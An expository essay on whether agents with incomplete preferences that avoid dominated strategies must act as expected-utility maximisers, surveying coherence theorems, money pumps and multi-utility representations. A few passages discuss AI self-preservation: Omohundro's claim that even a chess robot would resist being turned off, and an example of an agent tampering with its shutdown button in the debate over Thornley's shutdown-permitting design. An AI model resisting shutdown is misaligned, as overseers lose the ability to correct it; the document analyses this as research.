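# Must agents with incomplete preferences that avoid dominated strategies act as if they maximise a utility function?

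## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and declines to trade it for a long-lost wedding album. Had it owned the album, it would have declined to trade it for the egg. Adding a dollar to the item on offer would not change its choice in either case. Standard decision theory cannot describe this agent, because it represents agents with a utility function, a rule that assigns every option a number, higher for preferred options. A well-known argument holds that this omission does not matter for capable agents, because an agent that never ends up with something it considers worse than what it could have had must behave as if it were maximising some utility function.

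John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms, themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation, as *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable of all the axioms.

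### Gaps and indifference

An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it ranks X at least as high as Y. The other preference relations are defined in terms of weak preference.

- The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
- It is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other.
- It has a preferential gap between X and Y if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

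Preferences are complete when they contain no gaps. They are transitive when an agent that weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats preferences as dispositions to choose, because he aims to predict what AI systems would do and doesn't need to attribute mental states to them. On that reading, completeness can seem guaranteed. If an agent has to take either the egg or the album and always takes the egg, it prefers the egg. If it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, it may seem that it must be indifferent.

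That last inference doesn't follow, as a second experiment shows. Suppose the agent has no preference between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills. If we add an eleventh bill to either pot, the agent will prefer that pot. It was indifferent between the two, so even the smallest improvement to one (a "sweetening") makes it prefer that one, and the smallest deterioration (a "souring") makes it prefer the other. But when we add a dollar to the egg, the agent still has no preference between the egg and the album, even though it prefers an egg with a dollar to the same egg without one.

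The test relies on transitivity. Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y and strictly prefers X+ to X. It weakly prefers X+ to X and X to Y, so it weakly prefers X+ to Y. If it also weakly preferred Y to X+, then by transitivity it would weakly prefer X to X+, which contradicts its strict preference for X+. It must therefore strictly prefer X+ to Y. So if an agent with transitive preferences strictly prefers X+ to X but not to Y, it is not indifferent between X and Y.

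Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls this pattern insensitivity to mild sweetening. He adds that the attitude may be a kind of tortured ambivalence, though the definition doesn't require turmoil. The word "mild" matters because a gap can remain after a small improvement but close after a larger one. Adding a million dollars to the egg, for example, might well settle the question. One could also imagine a gap that every sweetening closes, however small. In practice it would be hard to tell from indifference, and nothing below depends on such cases.

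### Why no utility function reproduces the gap

A is the egg, A+ is the egg with an extra dollar, and B is the album. A utility function u that reproduced the agent's preferences would assign a higher number to whichever of two options the agent strictly preferred, and equal numbers if it strictly preferred neither.

1. The agent has no strict preference between A and B, so u(A) = u(B).
2. It has no strict preference between A+ and B, so u(A+) = u(B).
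3. Then u(A+) = u(A), but the agent strictly prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+) > u(A).

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give the same proof using pizza. Their agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. They call preferences "strongly incomplete" when they contain this pattern, and argue that a utility function can represent the preferences when they don't. So a gap between two options rules out a utility function only if it remains after one of them is sweetened (made slightly better).

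The proof concerns the agent's preferences, including its lack of preference between certain options. It does not yet settle whether some utility function fits the agent's behaviour. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album still takes one of them, and an onlooker who sees only that choice could describe it as a preference. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from this difference between what an agent prefers and what it does.

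### A running example

A numerical version of the case makes the later arguments easier to check. Two utility functions score five options. A is the egg and B is the album. A plus sign means an extra dollar, and a minus sign means a dollar less. Each extra dollar adds one point on both functions.

| Option | First function | Second function | Written as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 11 | 1 | (11, 1) |
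| A | 10 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| A− | 9 | −1 | (9, −1) |
| B+ | 1 | 11 | (1, 11) |
| B | 0 | 10 | (0, 10) |

The agent weakly prefers one option to another exactly when both functions score it at least as high. Both functions rank A+ above A, A above A−, and B+ above B, so the agent has those strict preferences. But the first function ranks every A-type option above every B-type option and the second does the reverse, so there is a gap between the options in each of the six mixed pairs. If A is sweetened by one point, to (11, 1), or by nine, to (19, 9), the functions still rank it and B, at (0, 10), in opposite orders. At ten points the gap closes and the agent prefers the sweetened option, because (20, 10) scores the same as B on the second function and higher on the first.

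The pairs don't specify how much a point on the first function is worth in points on the second, so someone who adds the two columns together introduces a trade-off that the agent lacks. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* describes representing incomplete preferences in this way, by vectors or sets of utility functions, as the dominant tradition in the field.

### Plans, dominated strategies and completions

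A decision tree represents a sequence of choices. Each choice leads either to another point in the tree or to a final outcome. A plan, also called a strategy or policy, specifies what to choose at every choice point. If chance plays no part, each plan leads to exactly one final outcome.

A plan is a dominated strategy if the agent strictly disprefers its result to the result of another available plan. Suppose a tree offers three plans, which end in A, A− and B. The plan that ends in A− is dominated, because the agent could have had A and strictly prefers it. The plan that ends in B is not dominated, since the agent prefers neither of the other results to B. It may also happen that the last step on the way to A− was a choice between A− and B, where the agent had no preference either way. Dominance is a fact about whole plans, and no single choice need look like a mistake. (A series of offers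 that exploits this is a money pump.)

This definition applies only when each plan's outcome is certain. When a plan's outcome depends on chance, "worse by the agent's own lights" needs a further criterion, and there is more than one candidate.

A completion of an agent's preferences is a complete ordering that keeps all the agent's strict preferences and indifferences and adds one or the other wherever the agent has neither. Incomplete preferences usually have many completions. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) counts five for a case with three options, two of them ranked against each other and the third comparable with neither. The third can go on top, in the middle or at the bottom, or tie with either of the others. The five options of the running example have twenty-five completions, ten of them without ties. The first function alone yields one with every A-type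 option above every B-type option, and the second yields one with every B-type option above every A-type option. Adding the scores yields another, in which A+ ties with B+ at 12, A ties with B at 10, and A− comes last at 8.

A representative is a single utility function that yields a completion. An agent acts according to a representative if it always picks an option with the highest utility under that function; if several tie, it may pick any of them. An agent that always took the best A-type option when any were on offer would be acting according to the first function, and the three-line proof does not rule this out. A representative misdescribes the agent's preferences because it fills in their gaps, but it may still predict the agent's choices.

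### The coherence argument

The argument under examination usually speaks of *expected* utility. Bales introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3. Expected utility replaces the money with utilities and the coin's odds with the agent's own degrees of belief:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(a, s)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in s, and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of a in s. If the outcome of each act is certain, maximising expected utility means picking the act with the highest utility.

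In outline, the coherence argument runs:

1. If no utility function represents an agent as an expected utility maximiser, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies.
3. Therefore some utility function will represent each of them as an expected utility maximiser.

Bales traces arguments of this shape to work by Steve Omohundro in 2007 and 2008 and by Eliezer Yudkowsky from 2015 on. Proponents usually support the first premise by citing mathematical theorems. The second rests on a guess that incentives will lead developers to work hard to make their systems competent, and a competent system does not throw away things it values. The conclusion is only about behaviour, so the system need not store a utility function or calculate with one, as long as it behaves as if it did. Bales adopts this weaker "as if" version because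 it is enough for prediction.

If an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies in every decision tree it might face, then either the first premise is false or "represents" has to mean something looser than reproducing the agent's preferences. We therefore need a separate test of whether a utility function fits the agent's behaviour.

The argument appeals to people who reason about advanced AI because it is short and seems to predict the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet, without any details of how they work. Bales remarks that it is otherwise hard to speculate about such systems with confidence. Writers who accept the argument often go on to infer that these systems would gather resources and resist being shut down, but those inferences require further steps. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives twitching the top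 score, but this doesn't make it dangerous. Bales therefore lists as a separate premise that knowing an AI system maximises expected utility helps to predict its actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that coherence alone is not informative, and that conclusions about what maximisers will do typically need further assumptions.

The argument also matters for the design of AI agents. Petersen was responding to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that let people shut them down, and that proposal depends on preferential gaps. If capable agents cannot keep such gaps, or keep them but act as if they had none, the proposal may not work.

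### What "acts as if" can describe

People who disagree about the coherence argument sometimes have different behaviour in mind when they say that an agent acts as if it maximised a utility function.

They may mean one run of choices, the path the agent takes through a decision tree. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. The mule picks arbitrarily. Once it is walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up by treating it as a mule that prefers hay. That description fits this walk but is not a reliable guide to the next one.

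A whole policy includes what the agent would do at points of the tree that it never reaches. A utility function that matches the path taken might fail at one of those other points, so a match with the whole policy is stronger evidence than a match with the path, though it still concerns only one plan in one tree.

The most demanding reading covers the agent's dispositions across many menus, where a menu is the set of options available at one time. In an exchange below his article, Petersen considers the menu {A, A+, B}, from which his agent will take A+ or B but never A. Taking B today doesn't show that the agent strictly prefers B to A+, because it might take A+ from the same menu tomorrow. Indifference between the two would explain both choices, so more menus are needed to rule it out. Suppose the agent is also disposed sometimes to take A from {A, B} and sometimes to take B from {A+, B}.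 A single function that fitted both choices would have to score A at least as high as B and B at least as high as A+. It would then score A at least as high as A+, although the agent strictly prefers A+ to A. This is the three-line proof with choices in place of preferences. Whether an agent can keep such dispositions through a long series of choices while avoiding dominated results is a separate question.

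In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth doubts that the wider reading is the useful one for shutdown. As he understands Petersen's proposed choice rule, the agent somehow selects a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that agree with the plan. If the plan involves tampering with the shutdown button, Wentworth finds little comfort in the fact that the agent might equally have selected another. Petersen replies that the agent had several plans open to it when it chose and no preference among them, and that its later conduct cannot turn the choice into a preference. Both descriptions can be true of the same agent, because Wentworth is describing a policy once the agent has adopted it and Petersen is describing the range of policies it could have adopted.

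## Checking which theorem the claim rests on

The coherence argument needs a theorem showing that an agent that avoids dominated strategies can be represented by a utility function. The theorem can't assume complete preferences, because the dispute is over whether capable agents must have them. Proponents tend to cite several famous theorems at once, so it helps to check whether each one assumes completeness and whether it is about dominated strategies.

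### Where the claim came from

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, seems to have been the first to make the claim about AI. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he argued that a system that can improve itself will remove whatever exposes it to loss or death, and that all such systems will converge on the behaviour of a rational economic agent, whether developers start with neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem-provers. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he gave the supporting mathematics and claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Omohundro (2008) built on that result to argue that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful.

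In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will spend a lot of money on taxis between the three cities. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI, retells the example and concludes, much more generally, that if an agent's behaviour doesn't fit any consistent ordering of outcomes, the agent must be executing dominated strategies. Yudkowsky defended the same idea at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he named Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as professional-grade versions of his informal demonstrations.

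The taxi example shows that cycles of strict preference are costly, but the agent with the egg and the album has no such cycles. Thornley argues that Omohundro's derivation goes wrong because Omohundro mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity, and then assumed that any transitive relation ranks every option against every other. Thornley also objects to the part of the derivation that deals with chance. Omohundro presented that part as a simpler version of an argument by Green (1987), but Green had assumed all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except the one he was defending.

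### Theorems about preferences

Thornley went through the usual citations for this claim one by one in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Two of its four axioms are completeness, which rules out gaps in preferences, and transitivity. The other two govern how preferences carry over to mixtures of lotteries, where the mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise.

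- **Independence:** if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1 it strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.
- **Continuity:** if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 make it strictly prefer pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and Y to qX + (1 − q)Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. Completeness is one of the axioms, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a gap between the egg and the album. The theorem also doesn't cover dominated strategies, because its axioms concern how an agent ranks lotteries, not the sequences of choices it makes or what it could have had instead.

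Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's theorem constructs them from the agent's preferences, along with the utilities. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem does something similar for an agent that ranks propositions. Both assume a complete ordering, and neither has anything to do with dominated strategies. (There are representation theorems that do without completeness, but they generally yield a set of utility functions instead of one.)

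### Theorems about beliefs

The Dutch book theorems do involve a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it won't. They regard 60p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and also for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they pay £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. In general, a bookmaker can get an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A related theorem shows that a bookmaker can also guarantee a loss for agents that don't revise their beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule for taking in new evidence.

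These results restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. An agent can have faultless probabilities for whether the egg is genuine and still have no preference between the egg and the album. The same is true of Cox's theorem, which doesn't involve losses and shows only that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the same structure as probabilities.

### The complete class theorem

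Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is the most promising candidate, because it connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility. In the theorem's setting, an agent doesn't know which of several states of the world is actual. It makes an observation and then acts, following a policy that assigns an action to each possible observation. Each policy has a utility in each state, or an average utility if chance plays a part, so we can write it as a list of numbers, one for each state. One policy strictly dominates another if its numbers are at least as high in every state and higher in at least one.

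According to the theorem, no available policy strictly dominates the agent's policy if and only if the agent's policy maximises expected utility under some probabilities that give every state a positive chance. The agent needn't start with any probabilities, because they are derived in the proof.

A bet on a coin shows how this works and why the theorem needs one more condition. A commenter on *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, imagines an agent that values money linearly. It can stake a dollar on heads or tails and receive three dollars if it wins, or it can pass. With the net gain for heads written first, the options are:

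- Bet on heads: (2, −1)
- Bet on tails: (−1, 2)
- Pass: (0, 0)

Neither bet dominates passing, since each does worse than passing in one of the two states. But passing never maximises expected utility. If the probability of heads is p, a bet on heads is worth 3p − 1 and a bet on tails is worth 2 − 3p. Whatever p is, at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more.

The missing condition is that the agent can mix its options. Suppose it can toss a second coin to decide which bet to place. This policy is worth 0.5 on average in both states, so it dominates passing. Plotted with one axis for each state, the mixtures fill a triangle whose corners are the three options. The undominated policies lie on the edge between the two bets, and an arrow at right angles to that edge points in the direction (1, 1). The arrow's components can't be negative at an undominated point, so we can scale them to add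 up to one and read them as probabilities, here (0.5, 0.5). If heads and tails have these probabilities, every policy on the edge maximises expected utility. In the same discussion, Wentworth describes this geometric argument as the standard mental picture behind such results.

We rely on completeness before the geometry begins, when we write one number for each policy in each state. Suppose a policy yields the egg if the coin lands heads and the album if it lands tails. To plot it, we need one number for the egg and one for the album, but we have no such numbers because no single utility function reproduces this agent's preferences. Without them, we can't plot the policy, so we can't draw the arrow or read off the probabilities. We could give each of the agent's two utility functions its own axis in each state, but the resulting weights would then set a rate of exchange between the functions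 as well as a probability for each state, and the agent has no such rate.

| Theorem | Conclusion | Does it assume complete preferences? | Does it involve dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy four axioms maximise expected utility | Yes | No |
| Savage | The same, with probabilities derived from preferences | Yes | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | The same, for preferences between propositions | Yes | No |
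| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the rules of probability or updating expose the agent to a sure loss | No, but they don't restrict preferences either | Yes |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | No, it is only about belief | No |
| Complete class | Undominated policies maximise expected utility under some probabilities | Yes, through one utility for each outcome | Yes |

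None of these theorems proves, without assuming completeness, that agents who avoid dominated strategies must act as if they maximise a utility function. Thornley concludes that the first premise of the coherence argument is false as a claim about existing theorems. That seems right, but a separate argument might still show that agents with incomplete preferences are exploitable.

### Arguing for the axioms one by one

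One could argue for the four axioms by showing that violating any of them exposes an agent to a money pump, and then apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of such money pumps in 2022 to show that rationality requires the axioms, which is a different claim from predicting that advanced AI agents will satisfy them. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so if the pump for completeness fails, those three fail too.

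Bales accepts that there are exploitability arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but says that nobody has provided one for continuity. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may look odd. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that every advanced system would avoid it. For example, an AI that assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it.

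Bales thinks the argument could survive in a weaker form. Its defenders could drop continuity, though the resulting model may not predict much, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. He also criticises the claims that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and that we can predict the behaviour of expected utility maximisers. Harris, in a summary for the Global Priorities Institute, reports that Bales rejects all three.

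Yudkowsky replied to Thornley by offering to supply the missing axioms himself. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay him a penny for each trade around the cycle. He would swap options that the agent can't compare "in whatever direction is most useful for completing money-pump cycles", and he wouldn't expect the agent to object, since it has no preference either way. He argued that this, combined with the complete class theorem, gives at least one coherence theorem.

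To test this, suppose the agent starts with A. Yudkowsky offers B in exchange for A, and then A− in exchange for B. The agent has no preference between the two items in either swap. It loses only if it accepts both offers, because it then ends up with A− when it could have kept A. An agent that tossed a coin at each offer would end up with A− a quarter of the time. Refusing one of the swaps would leave the agent no worse off by its own preferences, and wouldn't go against any of them.

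The reply would work if "no preference either way" meant indifference. An indifferent agent can accept every even swap without harm, because after swapping A for B it would strictly prefer B to the worse A− and turn down the second offer. An agent with a gap between A and B may also have one between A− and B, so its preferences alone may not rule out the second swap. It needs a further rule about which swaps to accept, such as Thornley's rule of never choosing an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. Yudkowsky has shown that an agent that accepts every swap across a gap is exploitable, which constrains how such agents can behave, but he hasn't shown that every agent with gaps accepts every swap.

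Yudkowsky also objected more generally that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock either, because a rock has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, doesn't look Bayesian and isn't dominated. Thornley answered that a rock is a poor comparison, since we can represent it as indifferent between everything and therefore as having complete preferences. As an example, he offered an agent, as powerful as you like, that strictly prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between each of them and B. Yudkowsky still wanted to see what the agent would do when given particular inputs. That is a fair request, because a list of preferences doesn't specify behaviour without a rule for choosing.

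### The dispute over the word "theorem"

Some readers thought Thornley was quarrelling over a word. In a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that of course there are theorems relevant to whether agents are coherent. By the same reasoning, he wrote, one could announce that there are no voting impossibility theorems and then dispute the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly argued that plain-English accounts of theorems always leave out some assumptions, and that it is unreasonable to call a summary false for that reason alone.

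Shah also proved a small theorem of his own. Suppose that, for any current world and any proposed alternative, there is a number representing how much the agent would pay to switch. If nobody can lead the agent round a loop of worlds in which its payments add up to more than zero, then its preferences contain no cycles, because any cycle would be such a loop. Shah acknowledged that this set-up assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every possible switch. Thornley accepted the proof but denied that the result was the kind of theorem the coherence argument needs, because it rules out only cycles.

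By the end of the exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed that if an agent has complete and transitive preferences, then it either maximises expected utility or is liable to pursue dominated strategies. They still disagreed about whether it matters when people leave out the condition. Shah has a point about ordinary summaries, and the title of Thornley's post is needlessly provocative if "coherence theorem" just means a theorem that bears on coherence. But completeness is part of what the coherence argument sets out to prove, so anyone who uses the theorem in that argument can't treat completeness as a technicality. The comparison with Arrow's theorem supports this, because that theorem is about voting systems that take in rankings, and nobody could use it on its own to draw conclusions about a system in which voters give scores.

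### A toy coherence theorem

In August 2024, Wentworth and Lorell published *A simple toy coherence theorem*, which involves no trades or adversaries. Its setting is a deterministic Markov decision process. At each time, the agent takes an action, and the current state and action determine the next state. The agent's policy can depend only on the time and the current state. Value depends only on the final state.

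They prove that some policies are optimal only under the trivial assignment that gives every final state the same value. For example, if always staying put is optimal when every state is within reach, each state must be at least as good as all the others, so they all have the same value.

The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the highest value the agent can still reach from it:

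V[S, t] = max V[S′, t + 1], over all states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

Suppose that an agent can reach both X and Y from either of two states, and its policy goes to X from one and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must each be at least as valuable as the other, so their values are equal. The final states they lead to must therefore have equal values too. Wentworth and Lorell call this pair of choices an inconsistent revealed preference. If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if those states all have the same value. Wentworth and Lorell show how to construct non-uniform values for which the policy is optimal when no chain links them all.

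This theorem is about behaviour, but its test is whether that behaviour is optimal under a single value function, and an agent can fail the test without pursuing a dominated strategy. For example, an agent might have one move left and give up what it has only for something it strictly prefers.

| Where the agent is | What it can end up with | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | A |
| B | A, A+ or B | B |
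| A+ | A+ or B | A+ |
| Empty-handed | A or A+ | A+ |

The agent sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A, so a utility function would have to give A and B equal values. The agent also picks both ways between A+ and B, so those must have equal values too. All three would then have the same value, which doesn't explain why the agent takes A+ over A when it holds nothing. Yet the agent doesn't end up in any row with something it strictly disprefers to what it could have had.

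Wentworth and Lorell would reply that coherence is about revealed preferences, and that an agent with some other kind of preferences still reveals preferences through its choices. That is true, so their theorem is relevant to whether one utility function fits an agent's choices. But it doesn't show that every agent whose choices fit no utility function ends up worse off by its own preferences.

They acknowledge the theorem's limits. It involves no uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. The agent also has no memory apart from the state. Thornley's rule depends on which options the agent has turned down, so a policy in this setting can follow the rule only if the state includes a record of them.

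The restriction to final states also answers the common objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If we can reward earlier steps however we like, every policy is optimal for some utility function, because we can reward whatever the policy does. For example, we could give a trading agent one point for each legal trade that a pure profit-seeker would make and one point for holding back whenever the profit-seeker would break the law. The agent would then maximise utility without breaking the law for profit. A comment below *A simple toy coherence theorem* accuses defenders of coherence arguments of conflating two claims. It is easy to show that some utility function represents an agent, but showing that the agent will maximise over the particular resources that would make it dangerous takes a further argument.

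Wentworth has conceded much of the point about the classic theorems. Before the toy theorem appeared, a LessWrong user who had looked for a written refutation of Thornley and found none asked *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* Wentworth answered that Thornley's arguments were "not quite right in a few ways" but close to an important truth. In his view, the classic theorems derive expected utility maximisation from lists of properties, and it isn't obvious that a powerful agent must have those properties. A theorem about powerful agents would first need a mathematical definition of one. His best candidate starts from the ability to push distant parts of the world into a relatively small number of states. He argues that this is equivalent to maximising a utility function, and describes it as a likely piece of a future theorem. Thornley allows that AI agents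 trained in standard ways may turn out to be expected utility maximisers for reasons unrelated to coherence.

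## Representing incomplete preferences and choosing where they are silent

Thornley's counterexample was an agent with a preferential gap, and Yudkowsky asked what that agent would do. To answer him, we need an exact description of the agent's preferences and a rule for choosing between options those preferences don't rank. Mathematicians and economists have proved strong theorems about how to describe incomplete preferences, but the theorems don't provide the rule. Two agents with identical preferences can behave quite differently if they follow different rules.

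### Filling the gaps in every possible way

Suppose an agent has transitive preferences over a finite set of options, with a gap between X and Y. We can fill the gap by putting X above Y and adding whatever preferences follow. If the agent weakly prefers V to X, and Y to Z, then V must now go above Z. This would contradict the agent's existing preferences only if it weakly preferred Z to V. But then, by transitivity, it would weakly prefer Y to X, and there would have been no gap. We could just as well have put Y above X. Repeating this step until no gaps remain gives a completion. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that we can extend any partial order in this way, even on an infinite set.

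Since we can fill each gap in either direction, the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every completion ranks X at least as high as Y. In other words, the agent's preferences are the intersection of their completions, a result that goes back to Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller in 1941. They also asked for the smallest number of complete orderings whose intersection gives the agent's preferences. In the running example, two of the twenty-five completions are enough, namely the ones that the two scoring functions yield.

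The set of all completions therefore represents the agent's preferences exactly, but no single completion does. The same holds when chance is involved, except that the utility functions must also rank lotteries correctly.

### One utility function or a set of them

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, looked for a single utility function that never contradicts the agent. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, states the condition exactly. For any lotteries p and q:

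- if the agent strictly prefers p to q, the function's expected value is higher for p;
- if the agent is indifferent between p and q, the expected values are equal.

The utility function does not have to meet any condition where the agent's preferences have gaps. An agent that maximises such a function always ends up with a maximal option, meaning that it strictly prefers no other available option to that one.

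The summed scores in the running example are a function of this kind, because they respect every strict preference. But the sum also puts A+ two points above A and two points above B, although the agent strictly prefers A+ to A and has a gap between A+ and B. Someone who saw only the sums couldn't tell which was which. That is why nobody can read Aumann's function backwards to recover the preferences. (Aumann published a correction to the paper in 1964 and another in 2019.)

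Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that a theory without completeness would need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but didn't develop one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) did so in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. Their theorem covers reflexive and transitive preferences over lotteries whose prizes form a compact metric space. Any finite set of prizes qualifies, and so does a range of money amounts that includes its endpoints. The theorem has two axioms.

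- **Independence:** this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom with weak preference in place of strict preference.
- **Continuity:** if the lotteries p₁, p₂, … converge to p, the lotteries q₁, q₂, … converge to q, and the agent weakly prefers each pₙ to qₙ, then it weakly prefers p to q.

The preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

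p ≿ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

Here p ≿ q means that the agent weakly prefers p to q, and E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. This representation works in both directions, because when neither p ≿ q nor q ≿ p holds, the functions in the set disagree about which option has the higher expected value.

The set is not quite unique. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set by adding functions together, multiplying them by non-negative numbers, adding constants and taking limits. We could therefore include the sum of the running example's two functions as a third function without changing the preferences represented, because whenever both functions rank one option at least as high as another, so does their sum.

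Under the same axioms, they also show that a continuous function of Aumann's kind exists. They build it by adding up functions from the set, with weights that shrink fast enough for an infinite sum to converge. If the agent strictly prefers p to q, p scores at least as high as q on every function and higher on at least one, so it also scores higher on the sum. Aumann used a weaker continuity condition and was pessimistic about infinite sets of prizes.

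A function in U may not be a completion of the agent's preferences, because it can give two options the same score when the agent strictly prefers one of them. For example, a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of A+ and a 10 per cent chance of B+ has expected scores of 10 on the first function and 2 on the second. The agent strictly prefers it to A, which scores (10, 0), but the two score equally on the first function. An agent that maximised the first function alone might therefore take A. Maximising a weighted sum of the two functions avoids this if the second also has some positive weight, however small. Evren notes that sets of the kind Dubra and colleagues use will typically either contain functions that miss strict preferences in this way or fail to be compact. He gives different axioms under which every function in the set gives a higher score to the strictly preferred option.

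A maximal option may also fail to maximise any weighted average of the functions. Add an option C that scores (4, 4) to a menu of A and B. The agent has no strict preference between C and either of them, so it may take C. But every weighted average of the two functions gives at least one of A and B a score of 5 or more, and gives C only 4. Evren proves that, for preferences meeting his axioms, this can't happen if the agent can also choose any mixture of the options on the menu. Here C is no longer maximal, because the agent strictly prefers a coin toss between A and B, which scores (5, 5).

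Gaps in preference can come from beliefs as well as tastes. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) surveys representations that use a set of utility functions, a set of probability distributions, or both. Truman Bewley developed the best-known version with several probability distributions in a 1986 paper, published in a journal in 2002. His agent has one utility function, and weakly prefers one act to another when the first act's expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. If the agent thinks the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn is between 40 and 60 per cent, it has a gap between a bet on red and a known 50 per cent chance of the same prize.

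### Preferences that need not be transitive

All of this assumes transitivity. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) thinks transitivity is too demanding when preferences are incomplete, because it can force an agent to compare options it has no good basis for comparing. His example is a teacher who has a range of marks for each student.

| Student | Maths | English |
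|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

When two ranges overlap in a subject, the teacher treats that subject as a draw. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English marks overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equal because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked, although transitivity would require her to put Ann above Carol.

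Bradley proposes a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976. If an agent weakly prefers α₁ to α₂, α₂ to α₃ and so on down to αₙ, it must not strictly prefer αₙ to α₁. The teacher's ranking satisfies this condition. Suzumura proved that preferences have a complete and transitive extension if and only if they are Suzumura consistent, so no weaker condition would guarantee one. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, drop even this condition and find a more complicated kind of expected-utility representation for any reflexive preferences that satisfy independence.

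Without transitivity, a rule that permits any maximal option can look odd. The teacher ranks nobody above Carol, so she may give Carol a prize. But she may not give it to Bob, whom she ranks equal to Carol, because she ranks Ann above him. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, excludes every option that a chain of indifferences links to an excluded option, so only Ann remains. Bradley proves that, for finite menus, this rule always permits at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. If they are also transitive, the rule permits exactly the maximal options.

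Bradley says that preferences satisfying his condition aren't vulnerable to money pumps. This is true for pumps that use a cycle, like Yudkowsky's taxi rides, but not for his two swaps across a preference gap, which need no cycle.

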